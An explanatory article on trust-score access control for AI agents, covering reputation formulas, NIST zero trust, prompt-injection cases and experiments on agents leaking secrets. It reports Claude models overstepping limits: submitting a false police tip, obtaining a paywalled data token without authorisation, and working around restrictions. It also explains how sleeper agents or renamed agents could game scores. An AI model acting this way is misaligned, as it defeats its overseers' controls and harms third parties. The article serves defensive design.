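# Trust-score-based access control for AI agents

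## What a trust score is and which actions it restricts

Trust-score-based access control uses a running estimate of how safely an AI agent acts to decide what the agent may do. The estimate is a number called the trust score, which software outside the agent compares with a threshold. If the score is below the threshold, the software refuses the action or withdraws the permission. An AI agent here is a language model with tools that let it change files, query databases, fill in web forms or send messages to other agents. A multi-agent system is a group of agents working on one job. The designs for language-model agents date from 2025 and 2026, but their main ideas come from older work on online marketplace ratings and corporate network security.

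Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the kind of event such controls are meant to prevent. The company's model Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July 2026 it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police form, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police found the tip in their records, marked as spam. Anthropic rated the real-world impact of this and its other cases as minimal.

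### Subjects, actions and resources

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may do what to which resource. Every request has a subject (the person or program asking), an action (reading, writing, deleting, sending) and a resource (a file, a database, a mailbox, another agent). For example, a sensible system lets a payroll clerk read last month's salary table but not delete it. The guiding principle is least privilege, which means that each subject gets only the permissions its job needs. This limits the damage from a mistake or a break-in.

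Administrators usually apply the principle through roles. They assign the clerk the role "payroll", which carries a list of permissions. The system checks the clerk's identity at login and then checks each action against the list. This takes few resources and is predictable and easy to audit. Its weakness is that everything on the list stays available for the whole session, whatever happens in the meantime, and anyone who steals the clerk's password gets every permission in the role.

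*Zero Trust Architecture*, published in 2020 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a different arrangement, which assumes that an attacker may already be inside the network. The system therefore evaluates each request before granting it and keeps evaluating throughout the session. Each decision can use facts that a role doesn't record, such as the time of day, the state of the laptop, what the same account did ten minutes earlier, or a trust score.

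### The three parts of a trust gate

A trust gate consists of the evidence that changes the score, the rule that compares the score with a threshold, and the enforcement point that applies the result. They are worth distinguishing because any one can fail while the others work.

A trust score can be based on almost any observable evidence, including tasks completed, forbidden actions attempted, complaints from other agents, a classifier's output for a message, and the origin of a document the agent has just read. The simplest access rule sets a minimum score for each action. Other rules divide scores into permission tiers, each with a fixed set of allowed actions, as in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and Amazon's graduated autonomy.

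In NIST's terminology, a policy engine decides whether to grant, deny or revoke access. A policy administrator turns the decision into commands, and a policy enforcement point between the subject and the resource opens or cuts the connection. These components communicate over a control plane, a channel logically separate from the one that carries ordinary work. The machines doing that work cannot reach the control plane directly. In a system of agents, the enforcement point might be a proxy in front of the browser or a wrapper around the file system. It might also check for a capability token, a short-lived signed permission for one kind of action on one resource, as in the AgentCap design.

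The police tip shows why the enforcement point belongs outside the model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had forbidden Claude to sign in anywhere, open accounts, buy things, give out personal data or send anything destructive, but its instructions did not rule out submitting forms. Limits written in a prompt hold only if the model interprets them as intended and then follows them, and it can't be relied on to follow them. Fortune notes that Anthropic attributed most of the behaviours it reported to "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. An enforcement point that blocks form submissions would have stopped the tip however the model had reasoned.

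A check outside the model is still only as good as its rule. An access token, for example, protects little if the party it is meant to keep out can get one by requesting it. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* describes a case in which Claude sought vote counts from a dashboard whose owner normally sells the data. Querying the dashboard required a token, so Claude requested one without authorisation from any human and obtained the counts.

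### From a record to a number

Online auctions faced the scoring problem early, since buyers there send money to strangers. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, gave a solution that takes one line of arithmetic. They count a participant's good and bad dealings and estimate the chance that the next one will be good:

trust = a / (a + b), where a = good dealings + 1 and b = bad dealings + 1.

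A score built this way from recorded behaviour is a reputation. An agent with seven good dealings and one bad one has a = 8 and b = 2, so its score is 0.8. A newcomer with no record has a = 1 and b = 1, so its score is 0.5.

The name comes from the beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each value from 0 to 1 is as the participant's true rate of good conduct. The numbers a and b determine its shape, and its mean is a / (a + b). The two added ones make the curve flat before any evidence arrives, so every rate starts out equally plausible. As evidence accumulates, the curve narrows around the observed rate.

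A gate that compares only the mean with a threshold does not account for how the distribution narrows as dealings accumulate. Three good dealings and no bad ones give a mean of 0.8, and so do 79 good and 19 bad, but the standard deviation is about 0.16 for the short record and 0.04 for the long one. Jøsang and Ismail do not make this comparison, but it follows from their formula. A threshold of 0.75 would admit both an agent with almost no record and one well known to misbehave about one time in five.

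A designer can use the same arithmetic to work out how many clean actions an agent needs to earn its permissions. A new agent needs eight to reach a threshold of 0.9, while an agent with one bad action on its record needs 17. A new agent needs 98 to reach 0.99, and a single bad action after that, however harmful, lowers its score only to 0.98.

Jøsang and Ismail observe that a good reputation is an asset its owner can cash in through one profitable fraud. They describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of the men had good ratings, which they had built up by making honest sales and rating each other favourably. The buyer grew suspicious just before paying. Among AI agents, the corresponding threat is the sleeper agent, which behaves well until some condition is met and then acts harmfully. If good behaviour raises its trust score, such an agent gains the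 permissions it needs to cause harm while its record still looks like an honest agent's.

Their paper has two devices that help somewhat. One is a forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the system multiplies the old totals whenever a new rating comes in, so that recent conduct counts for more. With a factor of 0.9, an agent with a long, spotless record settles at the equivalent of ten good actions and a score of about 0.92. One bad action lowers the score to 0.83, a much sharper fall than from 0.99 to 0.98, and ten further clean actions bring it back to 0.89. But this factor also prevents any agent from ever scoring above 0.92, so a threshold of 0.95 would permanently lock out every agent.

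The other method is to weight feedback by what was at stake. Jøsang and Ismail suggest tying the weight to the value of the transaction, so that many trivial sales cannot outweigh one large fraud. If a serious violation counts as ten bad actions, the agent with 98 clean ones falls to 0.90 at once. This penalty helps only after the violation, but a designer can also give low weight to the easy successes a sleeper agent would use to raise its score.

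This system adds up ratings from several sources, assuming they are independent, and can discount ratings from raters who have poor reputations themselves. Agents that praise each other violate this assumption, as the eBay sellers did. Participants can also escape their old records by changing names. This is a serious problem with software agents, because starting a new copy under a new name may take a second, and the formula gives that copy a score of 0.5 however low the previous one's score was.

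### NIST's trust algorithm

The precedent in network security is what NIST calls the trust algorithm, which the policy engine uses to decide whether to grant access. Its inputs are the request, the organisation's records on the subject, the condition of the subject's device, the resource's requirements, and outside intelligence about current threats. An organisation can combine these in two ways. A criteria-based algorithm grants access only if every condition listed for the resource is met. A score-based algorithm gives each source of information a value and a weight, computes a level of confidence, and grants access if the result exceeds the resource's threshold. Below the threshold, it can either refuse access or reduce the permission, for example by letting the subject read a file but not write to it.

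NIST also distinguishes "singular" algorithms from "contextual" ones. A singular algorithm evaluates each request alone, which is fast but lets an attack through if every step stays within the subject's role. A contextual algorithm also uses the subject's recent history. In NIST's example, an employee in human resources normally opens 20 to 30 personnel records a day. If the count suddenly passes 100, a contextual algorithm can raise an alert, while a singular one still treats each request as permitted. NIST prefers contextual algorithms where the infrastructure allows them, and considers that combining context with a score gives the most dynamic and fine-grained control.

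NIST gives no formula for the score and no recommended weights or thresholds, leaving each organisation to settle these through planning and testing. It expects that administrators may at first find the system denying requests it should approve, and will have to adjust the weights during a "tuning" phase. The length of that phase depends on how many wrong decisions the organisation can tolerate. Such a denial is a false restriction, which means refusing a legitimate action or demoting or isolating an honest agent. For example, the HR employee may have good reason to open 150 records in the week of the annual pay review. An automatic block would stop that work for the afternoon, whereas an alert might only lead to a phone call.

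### Why fixed permissions suit agents badly

In NIST's examples, the attacker is usually an insider or someone using a stolen account. But an AI agent can go wrong because of something it has read, even when the right person controls the account. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey of agent security by Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), bases its argument on this difference. Conventional systems check a subject once and then attach fixed permissions to its identity, which works for a program that follows the same logic every time. An agent's reliability changes from minute to minute with its context, the text it is working from, while its permissions stay the same. The survey calls this gap a trust-authorization mismatch.

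The main example is a prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in content that an agent reads redirect the agent. A user browses a webpage with an assistant that can see the screen. An advertisement on the page contains an instruction to transfer money to a certain account, in text too small for a human to notice. The assistant mistakes the hidden text for the user's request, opens the banking app and starts filling in the transfer. No step violates a permission, because the assistant is allowed to read the screen and open apps.

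An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. Shi and colleagues write that in December 2025, the agent built into the Doubao AI Phone reportedly got many users' WeChat and Alipay accounts frozen. The users had asked it to grab tickets and flash-sale goods, and had given it permission to control the screen with no limit on how fast it could tap. It simulated taps so much faster than any human that the platforms mistook the users for bots.

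Shi and colleagues also offer a proof that fixed permissions must fail. It assumes a perfect checker that could determine in advance whether any given agent would ever take a forbidden action. For any program and input, one could build an agent that does nothing except run a simulation of the program on that input and delete the root directory if the program halts. Checking this agent would therefore determine whether the program halts. This is the halting problem, and a classic result in computer science is that no general method can solve it for all programs, so the checker cannot exist.

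Shi and colleagues conclude more from the proof than it supports. It rules out certifying every conceivable agent beforehand, but fixed permissions do not depend on such a certificate. If the agent has no permission to delete the root directory, the enforcement point refuses the deletion, whatever the agent computed before requesting it. Ordinary programs are unpredictable in the same technical sense, and operating systems have confined them with fixed permissions for decades. The result is also a problem for the proposed remedy, since a trust score cannot perfectly predict an arbitrary agent any more than a static checker can. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this limit for checks that examine one step at a time, because a harmless command to list the files in a directory may be preparation for deleting them.

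The same survey makes a plainer and more convincing argument. An agent with permission to read email can use it to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links, depending on what it has been reading and what it is now trying to do. Removing the permission makes the agent useless for email, but keeping it means a single malicious message can make the agent act against its owner's interests. Making the permission depend on the agent's current state is an attempt at a compromise.

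The trust score in Shi and colleagues' framework measures that state at the present moment, not the agent's reputation. An agent that has just read a hidden instruction may have a perfect record, so a score computed from past behaviour would not change until the damage had happened. The framework's score is the product of two quantities. The first depends on where the agent's information came from, how certain the model is, and whether repeated reasoning gives consistent answers. The second depends on how trustworthy the agent's planned tool is and how risky the material it will return is. Text from an unknown webpage lowers the score immediately, before the agent has done anything wrong.

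### Ranking actions by risk

Actions that can do more harm should require more trust. Shi and colleagues give every action three weights. Confidentiality measures how sensitive the data is, irreversibility measures how hard it would be to restore the earlier state, and scope measures how far the effects spread beyond the agent's own session. The action's risk is the largest of the three. The system divides the agent's trust score by this risk and compares the ratio with two thresholds. It lets the agent act alone above the upper threshold, requires human confirmation between the two, and blocks the action below the lower one.

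Using the largest weight instead of the average prevents low weights from hiding a serious risk. Suppose reading salary records gets 0.9 for confidentiality and 0.1 for each of the other two. The average is 0.37, about what a mildly inconvenient action would get, while the maximum is 0.9. The following table applies the three definitions to four everyday actions. The ratings are illustrative, since Shi and colleagues do not rate these cases.

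| Action | Confidentiality | Irreversibility | Scope | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a public file | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Overwrite a file | Low | High without a backup, low with one | Depends on who else uses the file | High without a backup |
| Read salary records | High | Low | Low while the data stays in the session | High |
| Message another agent | Depends on the contents | High, since nobody can unsend it | Medium to high, since the recipient may act on it | High |

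Reading a public file hardly needs restricting. Automatic backups, a remedy unrelated to trust, make overwriting reversible (see the table), so far more agents can safely have permission to do it. Backups don't help with salary records, because reading them can't be undone. Shi and colleagues put sending an email in the highest class of irreversibility, together with deleting logs. A message between agents may also contain a request. An agent without permission to delete a file can ask one that has it, and if the second agent complies, the first has got round its restriction. Designs that let one agent delegate a task and part of its permissions to another have to deal with this directly.

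Shi and colleagues illustrate the method with hand-assigned values for the bank transfer. They give the webpage a provenance score of 0.1 and the reading of its text a confidence of 0.9, and multiply these to get 0.09 for the agent's information. The plan gets 0.3 because a transfer is unrelated to what the user was doing. Multiplying 0.09 by 0.3 gives 0.027, and dividing that by the transfer's risk of 1.0 gives a ratio of 0.027. This is below the threshold of 1.5, so the system halts, identifies the advertisement as the source of the command, and asks the user to confirm. No experiment shows that a running system would arrive at such figures.

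No agent can meet the threshold in the example, a consequence that Shi and colleagues do not discuss. Trust in their framework cannot exceed 1, so with a risk of 1.0 the ratio of trust to risk cannot reach the threshold of 1.5, even for a flawless agent acting on a direct order from its user. In the Doubao case, a risk of 0.9 and a threshold of 1.2 would likewise require a trust of 1.08. The score therefore makes no difference for the most serious actions, which always require human approval. That may well be the right policy. Even if Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted ten thousand forms without a problem, it would have been unwise to let it send the police information about a murder on its own.

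Rating actions one at a time also overlooks the risk of combining them. An agent that can read the salary table can do little with it if it has no way to send anything out. If an agent can send messages but has seen nothing confidential, it can still mislead its colleagues or pass on an injection, but it has no secret to leak. An agent with both permissions can send out the whole table in a single message, and if it has also read a page with a hidden instruction, an outsider can choose the recipient. A gate that checks each request separately won't catch this, because the read and the later message are both permitted.

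A message's confidentiality therefore has to depend on what its sender has already read. Security engineers call this taint tracking. The system marks sensitive or untrusted data at the source and follows the mark wherever the data goes. This is feasible in ordinary software, where one can trace which variable feeds which, but it is an open problem inside a language model. Shi and colleagues' list of the field's unsolved tasks includes finding a way to prove that a given piece of output depends on a given piece of input. That leaves a cruder rule, under which the system treats everything an agent writes after opening the salary table as though it contained salaries. This rule closes the leak but also blocks harmless messages, so an agent that opened the table at nine cannot tell a colleague at ten that the meeting has moved.

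## An experiment on trust and the disclosure of sensitive data

An agent that has read a salary table may reveal salaries without any attacker's help, because a colleague asked for something related. In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens more often when the agent trusts the colleague. They ran 1,488 conversations between language-model agents and varied how much they told the agent holding the sensitive data to trust the other. Disclosure rose with trust for all four models. They also concluded that trust makes agents better at their joint task, which would force designers to trade safety against usefulness. Their evidence on disclosure is fairly good, but they report no measurements of task success.

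### Two agents and a secret

One agent, the custodian, holds sensitive data, and another, the seeker, asks it for help. In a payroll example from Xu and colleagues, a project manager's agent needs only the total of next quarter's staff costs for a budget. They call the least information needed to answer a request the "minimum necessary information". They predicted that a custodian with little trust in the seeker would give only the total, say $50,000 a month. With moderate trust it would add averages by role, such as $8,000 for senior engineers, and with high trust it would give a list of names and salaries.

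However, none of the 19 scenarios in their appendix involves this payroll request. Six take place in companies, where the custodian usually manages a gold warehouse and guards its password. Seven take place on a deep-sea expedition in 2125 and six in a Mars colony in 2135. Many of the secrets are short codes such as 0107, which an agent either gives away or keeps. The scenarios therefore did little to test the prediction that answers would become gradually more detailed.

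The trust levels are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, but these numbers do not appear in the printed instructions to the custodian. The instructions express high trust with a sentence such as "You trust Jay very much" and low trust with "You don't trust Jay at all". Some scenarios add a reason. In one, the distrusted Jay has abused the colony's medical supplies before, while the trusted Jay has proved responsible. Xu and colleagues also describe a gate on disclosures that loosens as trust rises, but they give no formula or settings for it. If their software did relax such a gate, part of the rise in disclosure was built into the set-up. They leave recording the gate's behaviour to future work.

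The models were DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, OpenAI's GPT and Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta. The technical reports cited for the first three date from 2023 and 2024, so these are old models. The agents talked through AgentScope, AutoGen or LangGraph, which are frameworks that pass messages between agents and control the order in which they speak. All four models ran in AgentScope, but the results for AutoGen and LangGraph cover only DeepSeek. There were six pairings of model and framework, 19 scenarios and three trust levels, so the 1,488 conversations come to about four for each combination.

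Xu and colleagues switched off tools and network access and cleared the agents' memory before each run. In the undefended runs, the custodian typically had the secret in its own instructions, along with a request to keep it safe, and had to decide what to write. The experiment therefore mainly shows how trust affects what a model chooses to disclose. It cannot show how well an access rule enforced by other software would work, because there are no separate results for the gate.

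### Over-exposure and authorization drift

The over-exposure rate is the share of conversations in which the final output contains anything beyond the minimum necessary information. A set of rules and a classifier flag the sensitive items. In the strict version, the permitted minimum is empty, so any sensitive item counts. The measure is all-or-nothing, so in the payroll example, one employee's job title would count as much as a full list of names, salaries and home addresses.

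Authorization drift is meant to capture how strongly exposure depends on trust. It is the variance of the exposure rates across the three trust levels:

drift = [(r₁ − m)² + (r₂ − m)² + (r₃ − m)²] / 3

Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rates at low, middle and high trust, and m is their mean. DeepSeek's rates in AgentScope were 0.12, 0.42 and 0.50, with a mean of 0.347. They differ from the mean by −0.227, 0.073 and 0.153. The squares of these differences are 0.0514, 0.0054 and 0.0235, which average 0.0268.

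Xu and colleagues also wrongly call this number a slope. DeepSeek's exposure rose by 0.38 while trust rose by 0.8, so the average slope is 0.475. If exposure had instead fallen from 0.50 to 0.12, the slope would be negative, but the variance would still be 0.0268. Their discussion also says that drift increases with trust, which is impossible because each drift value combines all three trust levels.

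Low drift also does not show that an agent is safe. In one scenario, a murder mystery game, the custodian should tell Jay a fictional password but keep the real one secret. DeepSeek, running in AgentScope, had an exposure rate of 1.0 in this scenario at every trust level, so its drift was zero. Xu and colleagues do not explain how their scoring separates the two passwords, so some of those disclosures may have been of the fictional one.

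### Exposure by model and framework

| Model and framework | Exposure at trust 0.1 | At 0.5 | At 0.9 | Published drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, AgentScope | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.0243 |
| DeepSeek, AgentScope | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.0268 |
| Qwen, AgentScope | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.0310 |
| Llama-3-8B, AgentScope | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.0783 |
| DeepSeek, AutoGen | 0.379 | 0.550 | 0.557 | 0.0068 |
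| DeepSeek, LangGraph | 0.261 | 0.462 | 0.468 | 0.0296 |

Exposure rose with each increase in trust in every row. Llama-3-8B's exposure rose most, from 0.05 to 0.71, mostly between middle and high trust. For GPT and DeepSeek, most of the increase came between low and middle trust. So the models share no trust level above which disclosure suddenly becomes likely, and a limit tuned on one model could be too high or too low for another.

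The framework affected exposure about as much as trust did. At low trust, DeepSeek's exposure was 0.12 in AgentScope and 0.379 in AutoGen, a difference of 0.26. Going from low to high trust also raised its exposure by an average of 0.26 across the three frameworks. At low trust, an AutoGen agent exposed almost as much as an AgentScope agent did at moderate trust.

The published drift value for LangGraph, 0.0296, is wrong; the framework's three rates give 0.0093. Xu and colleagues conclude from the higher figure that LangGraph responds most strongly to trust, but by their own rates AgentScope does.

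The averages also hide exceptions. In one scenario, where the seeker pretends that the custodian's boss has ordered a password change, DeepSeek's exposure in AutoGen fell from 0.8 at low trust to 0.4 at high trust. This may be chance, since there were so few conversations per combination, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is too small for fine-grained analysis. The consistent rise across all six rows is much better evidence than any single scenario.

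Average exposure was 0.41 for emergencies and requests outside the agreed task, against 0.20 for impersonation. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the more obvious warning signs in an impersonation attempt. Another reason may be that disclosure is sometimes sensible in an emergency. In one scenario, the gold warehouse is on fire, the manager cannot move the gold alone, and an employee needs the password to help. Under the strict measure, telling the employee counts as over-exposure, although many human managers would share the password.

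### Splitting the data and adding a guardian

Xu and colleagues tried two defences, each on DeepSeek and Llama-3-8B in AgentScope. The first splits the secret among several custodians, who cross-check requests. The seeker needs a minimum number of pieces to reconstruct the secret. The second adds a guardian agent, which follows a long list of anti-fraud instructions to check each reply before it is sent. The guardian can allow the reply, cut it down, refuse it or demand verification.

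| Model and defence | Exposure at trust 0.1 | At 0.5 | At 0.9 | Published drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, no defence | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.0268 |
| DeepSeek, split data | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.0055 |
| DeepSeek, guardian | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.0165 |
| Llama-3-8B, no defence | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.0783 |
| Llama-3-8B, split data | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.0091 |
| Llama-3-8B, guardian | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.0128 |

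At high trust, both defences cut Llama-3-8B's exposure roughly in half and DeepSeek's by about a fifth. At low trust, splitting the data raised exposure from 0.12 to 0.21 for DeepSeek and from 0.05 to 0.15 for Llama-3-8B. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the extra messages that splitting requires. They write that these messages contain no personal information but that their conservative measure counts them as slight exposure. If so, some of the other exposure rates may be too high for the same reason.

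For Llama-3-8B, both defences also raised exposure slightly at middle trust, so they helped only when the custodian trusted the seeker very much. They could still be worthwhile, since the undefended rate at that level was 0.71, but not for a designer who expects mostly low or moderate trust.

The drift figures overstate the benefit of splitting. Xu and colleagues report that it reduced DeepSeek's drift by 79.5%. Drift is a variance, so it shrinks when the lowest exposure rate rises, and some of the reduction came from DeepSeek leaking more at low trust. If exposure at low trust had stayed at 0.12, drift would have been 0.0126, a reduction of 53%. Xu and colleagues recommend using both defences together but did not test the combination.

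### The claimed trade-off with task success

Xu and colleagues write that task success also rises with trust. For example, they report that Llama-3-8B's success was about 0.22 and 0.05 under "no/low trust" and 0.71 under high trust. These are the model's exposure rates at middle, low and high trust, and the chart they cite plots exposure, according to its caption. They define no measure of success, and their main results table contains only exposure and drift. They most likely mistook an exposure chart for a success chart.

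The experiment therefore supports only half of the Trust-Vulnerability Paradox. Telling a custodian to trust a seeker increased disclosure, but the data do not show whether it also got more work done. For the same reason, the data do not establish the paper's claim that the defences do not materially reduce task success. A guardian that refused every request would reduce exposure to zero but make the custodian useless, and the published figures would not reveal the problem. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) describes a later design that is claimed to resolve the paradox.

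Adding a success score to these scenarios would not be straightforward, because in many of them the seeker's goal is to obtain the secret. The seeker succeeds only when the custodian discloses it, so a trade-off between task success and protecting the secret would follow from the definitions. A useful test needs tasks, like the payroll total, that an agent can complete without disclosing anything sensitive.

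*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 pairings of model and agent framework on 936 such tasks, built with email, calendars and other workplace software, and scored completion and leakage separately. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code completed 97.1% of the tasks and leaked protected information in 32.5%. Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's framework completed 99.0% and leaked in 94.4%, almost three times as many. The leakage rates are high partly because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked. The comparison between agents is still informative, and it shows that an agent can perform well without leaking nearly as often as the worst agents do.

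Other results look more like a trade-off between completing tasks and staying within permitted bounds. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses "authorization drift" differently, to mean an agent exceeding its permitted bounds while pursuing a user's goal, without an attacker. Among the 13 models tested, the more capable ones generally overstepped more often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 92% of runs and overstepped in 57%, while Llama 4 Maverick succeeded in 27% and overstepped in 3%. Part of the pattern arises because a model that does very little has few chances to overstep. On 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run succeeded without overstepping, so the extra access was usually unnecessary.

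*Loose Lips* by Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) is the closest test of whether instructions can reduce leakage without also reducing necessary disclosure. It paired agents built on fairly small Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models in conversations where each agent knew private facts about its own user. An instruction to protect privacy cut leakage by about 61% on average and left completeness, the share of necessary facts disclosed, almost unchanged (0.335 against 0.332). An instruction to put the task above everything else raised completeness by about 17% and leakage by 39%.

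Sharma and colleagues conclude that capability and leakage are structurally coupled. Their result for the task-first instruction supports this, but their result for the privacy instruction shows that much of the leakage did not increase completeness. A trade-off may well exist for agents that already disclose little beyond what the task needs, but most of the agents in these experiments disclose far more than that.

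### Granted trust and earned trust

In the undefended runs, Xu and colleagues assigned trust through the custodian's instructions, and they describe no software that computed a score from the seeker's behaviour. The gate on disclosures, as they describe it, also depended on the trust level they had chosen rather than the seeker's behaviour. The seeker's instructions were the same at every trust level. For example, the client who wants the warehouse password is equally determined to get it whether or not the custodian trusts him, so an accurate trust score would be low in both cases. The experiment thus measures the effect of granting trust, including to agents that do not deserve it, but not how accurately a score could identify those agents.

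The experiment bears on where a system should use its trust scores. A gate can use a score without showing it to any agent. If the system also tells a custodian that its colleague has a score of 0.9, the custodian may volunteer information that the gate was never designed to check. Keeping scores out of agents' instructions would avoid this effect, though an agent can still infer how trustworthy a colleague is from its past messages.

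There seems to be no direct replication on 2026 models. *The Interlocutor Effect* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) reports a similar experiment on older models, which varied one sentence about who would receive the answer. When answering in plain text, the models leaked personal data in 83.3% of cases when the recipient was a human user and 94.8% when it was an AI agent. The difference almost disappeared when the models had to answer in JSON, a structured data format. A follow-up on GPT-4o found that describing the recipient as a human software engineer also increased leakage, so the technical setting may matter more than whether the recipient is a machine. A controlled test on Llama 3.3 70B did not confirm the effect. The results therefore give some support to the idea that a sentence about the recipient can change disclosure, but the experiments did not vary trust itself.

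*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) studied trust that agents form from experience. Four agents had to escape from a room by combining the answers to four puzzles. Checking a teammate's puzzle cost a coin, and a wrong final password killed the agent that offered it. When one teammate proved reliable over several games, four of the six models checked roughly 60–85% less than versions that had no memory of earlier games. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, made 1.3 checks per game instead of 4.9. Checking increased again after that teammate made mistakes, and two mistakes close together caused more lasting suspicion than two far apart.

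Chen also provides evidence that trust can benefit agents, which the Trust Paradox experiment does not. In every scenario with an unreliable teammate, the model that formed trust fastest earned the most, and the model that never formed trust earned the least. Almost all of that second model's deaths came from the penalty for failing to decide. The game contained no confidential data, though, so it cannot show whether the trust that made agents decisive would also have made them disclose such data too freely.

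A designer may not need to settle that question for every kind of data. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested ten models in a workflow where one agent passes a question to a specialist with access to restricted records. The specialist could ask what the requester was allowed to see, but never did in 90 runs, and restricted information reached an unauthorised requester in 70 of them. Pay, the secret in the payroll example, never leaked in 30 runs, whereas performance ratings leaked in 21. Ma and colleagues then changed the workflow so that the specialist received the requester's permissions with the question. In 20 new runs with one model, no restricted information leaked and the requester always received an answer. This fix used the requester's existing permissions and needed no trust score.

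## A-Trust: filtering messages and removing agents that send bad ones

In the disclosure experiments, the agent that received a request also judged how far to trust the sender. A-Trust moves that judgement into separate software, which scores every message before delivery. *Attention Knows Whom to Trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) introduced it because language models tend to treat everything in their input alike, including other agents' errors and lies. The software withholds messages that score badly and removes an agent from the group if nearly all its recent messages score badly. It restricts only the sending of messages, not access to files, tools or databases.

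*ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026), an unrelated paper with a similar name, describes a defence against prompt injection for single agents. The defence starts from the user's request and admits only the parts of a webpage or email that the task needs.

### Six kinds of fault

A-Trust scores each message for factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, bias, clarity and language quality. These dimensions are adapted from the philosopher Paul Grice's cooperative principle, which describes what people expect of each other in conversation.

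The training data for the scoring contains more than 20,000 messages, each of which either has no fault or fails on exactly one dimension. The false statements come from FEVER, a dataset for testing fact-checkers, and the biased ones come from StereoSet, a collection of stereotyped sentences. GPT-4o wrote the illogical, irrelevant, unclear and badly written messages. In one irrelevant message, an agent asked to solve a sum about apples replies that honey never spoils.

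Because the examples of each fault come from a different source, a classifier trained on StereoSet sentences may partly learn to recognise StereoSet's style instead of bias. Testing it on more messages from the same dataset would not reveal this, so the later tests on real conversations between agents are more informative.

### From attention to scores

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it draws on the earlier ones, and attention weights determine how much each of them contributes. Components called attention heads compute these weights in parallel. The model that does the scoring, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has 32 layers of 32 heads. It scores a message in four steps:

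1. The software gives the model a context, consisting of an agent profile, the task and the earlier messages, followed by the new message.
2. For every head, it reads off the weights from the last token to each of the message's n tokens and takes their geometric mean, (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ)^(1/n).
3. It averages the results for head 1 across all 32 layers, then does the same for head 2, and so on. This leaves 32 numbers.
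4. Six logistic regressions, one for each dimension, each compute a weighted sum of the 32 numbers and convert it into a probability between 0 and 1.

He and colleagues trained each regression on 1,500 messages with the fault in question and 1,500 without it. They had noticed that faulty messages generally drew higher attention than sound ones, and that different faults activated different heads. Head 2 stood out for irrelevant messages, for example, and head 27 for badly written ones. These differences remain after the third step, which is a little surprising because head 2 in one layer has no particular connection with head 2 in the next.

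Each score is the estimated probability of a fault, so a score of 0.95 for logic means the message is very probably illogical, whereas 0.95 in Jøsang and Ismail's system would indicate an excellent record. The software flags and withholds a message if any of its six scores exceeds the threshold for that dimension.

The agents can run on a different model from the one that does the scoring, so an operator does not need access to the agents' internals. Scoring a message took 0.41 seconds on average, compared with 11.71 seconds for asking a language model to rate it.

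### Fitting the thresholds

He and colleagues chose each threshold on the labelled messages, using four rates. The true violation rate (TVR) is the share of faulty messages that the software flags, and the false benign rate (FBR) is the share that it lets through. For messages without the fault, the false violation rate (FVR) is the share that it flags and the true benign rate (TBR) is the share that it lets through. The best threshold is the one that maximises correct verdicts minus wrong ones:

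TVR + TBR − FVR − FBR

Only two of the four rates are independent. The software either flags a faulty message or lets it through, so FBR = 1 − TVR, and likewise TBR = 1 − FVR. Substituting these gives 2 × (TVR − FVR), which is twice Youden's J, a common criterion for setting cut-offs in medical tests.

The objective gives both error rates equal weight, whatever the share of malicious messages, so the weight of each individual mistake depends on that share. Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages are malicious. Missing one raises the miss rate by 1/50, while wrongly withholding a sound message raises the false violation rate by only 1/950, so one miss counts as much as 19 false restrictions. The two mistakes count equally only if half the messages are malicious, and if three quarters are, a false restriction counts three times as much as a miss. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*,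 derives the general rule and doubts that such shifting weights reflect what any decision-maker wants. A heavy penalty for misses may suit a system that is rarely attacked, but an operator should choose it deliberately.

The thresholds and their error rates on the labelled messages were as follows. The last column follows from the formula.

| Dimension | Threshold | Faulty messages missed | Other messages flagged | Value of the objective |
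|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.73 | 1% | 2% | 1.94 |
| Clarity | 0.95 | 2% | 9% | 1.78 |
| Quality | 0.70 | 5% | 6% | 1.78 |
| Logic | 0.60 | 5% | 9% | 1.72 |
| Bias | 0.35 | 7% | 10% | 1.66 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.56 | 9% | 33% | 1.16 |

The threshold of 0.6 applies only to logic. The threshold for clarity is much higher, and the one for bias is lower. He et al. chose 0.6 because it gave the best value of the objective on these messages, and it has no meaning beyond this scoring model and dataset.

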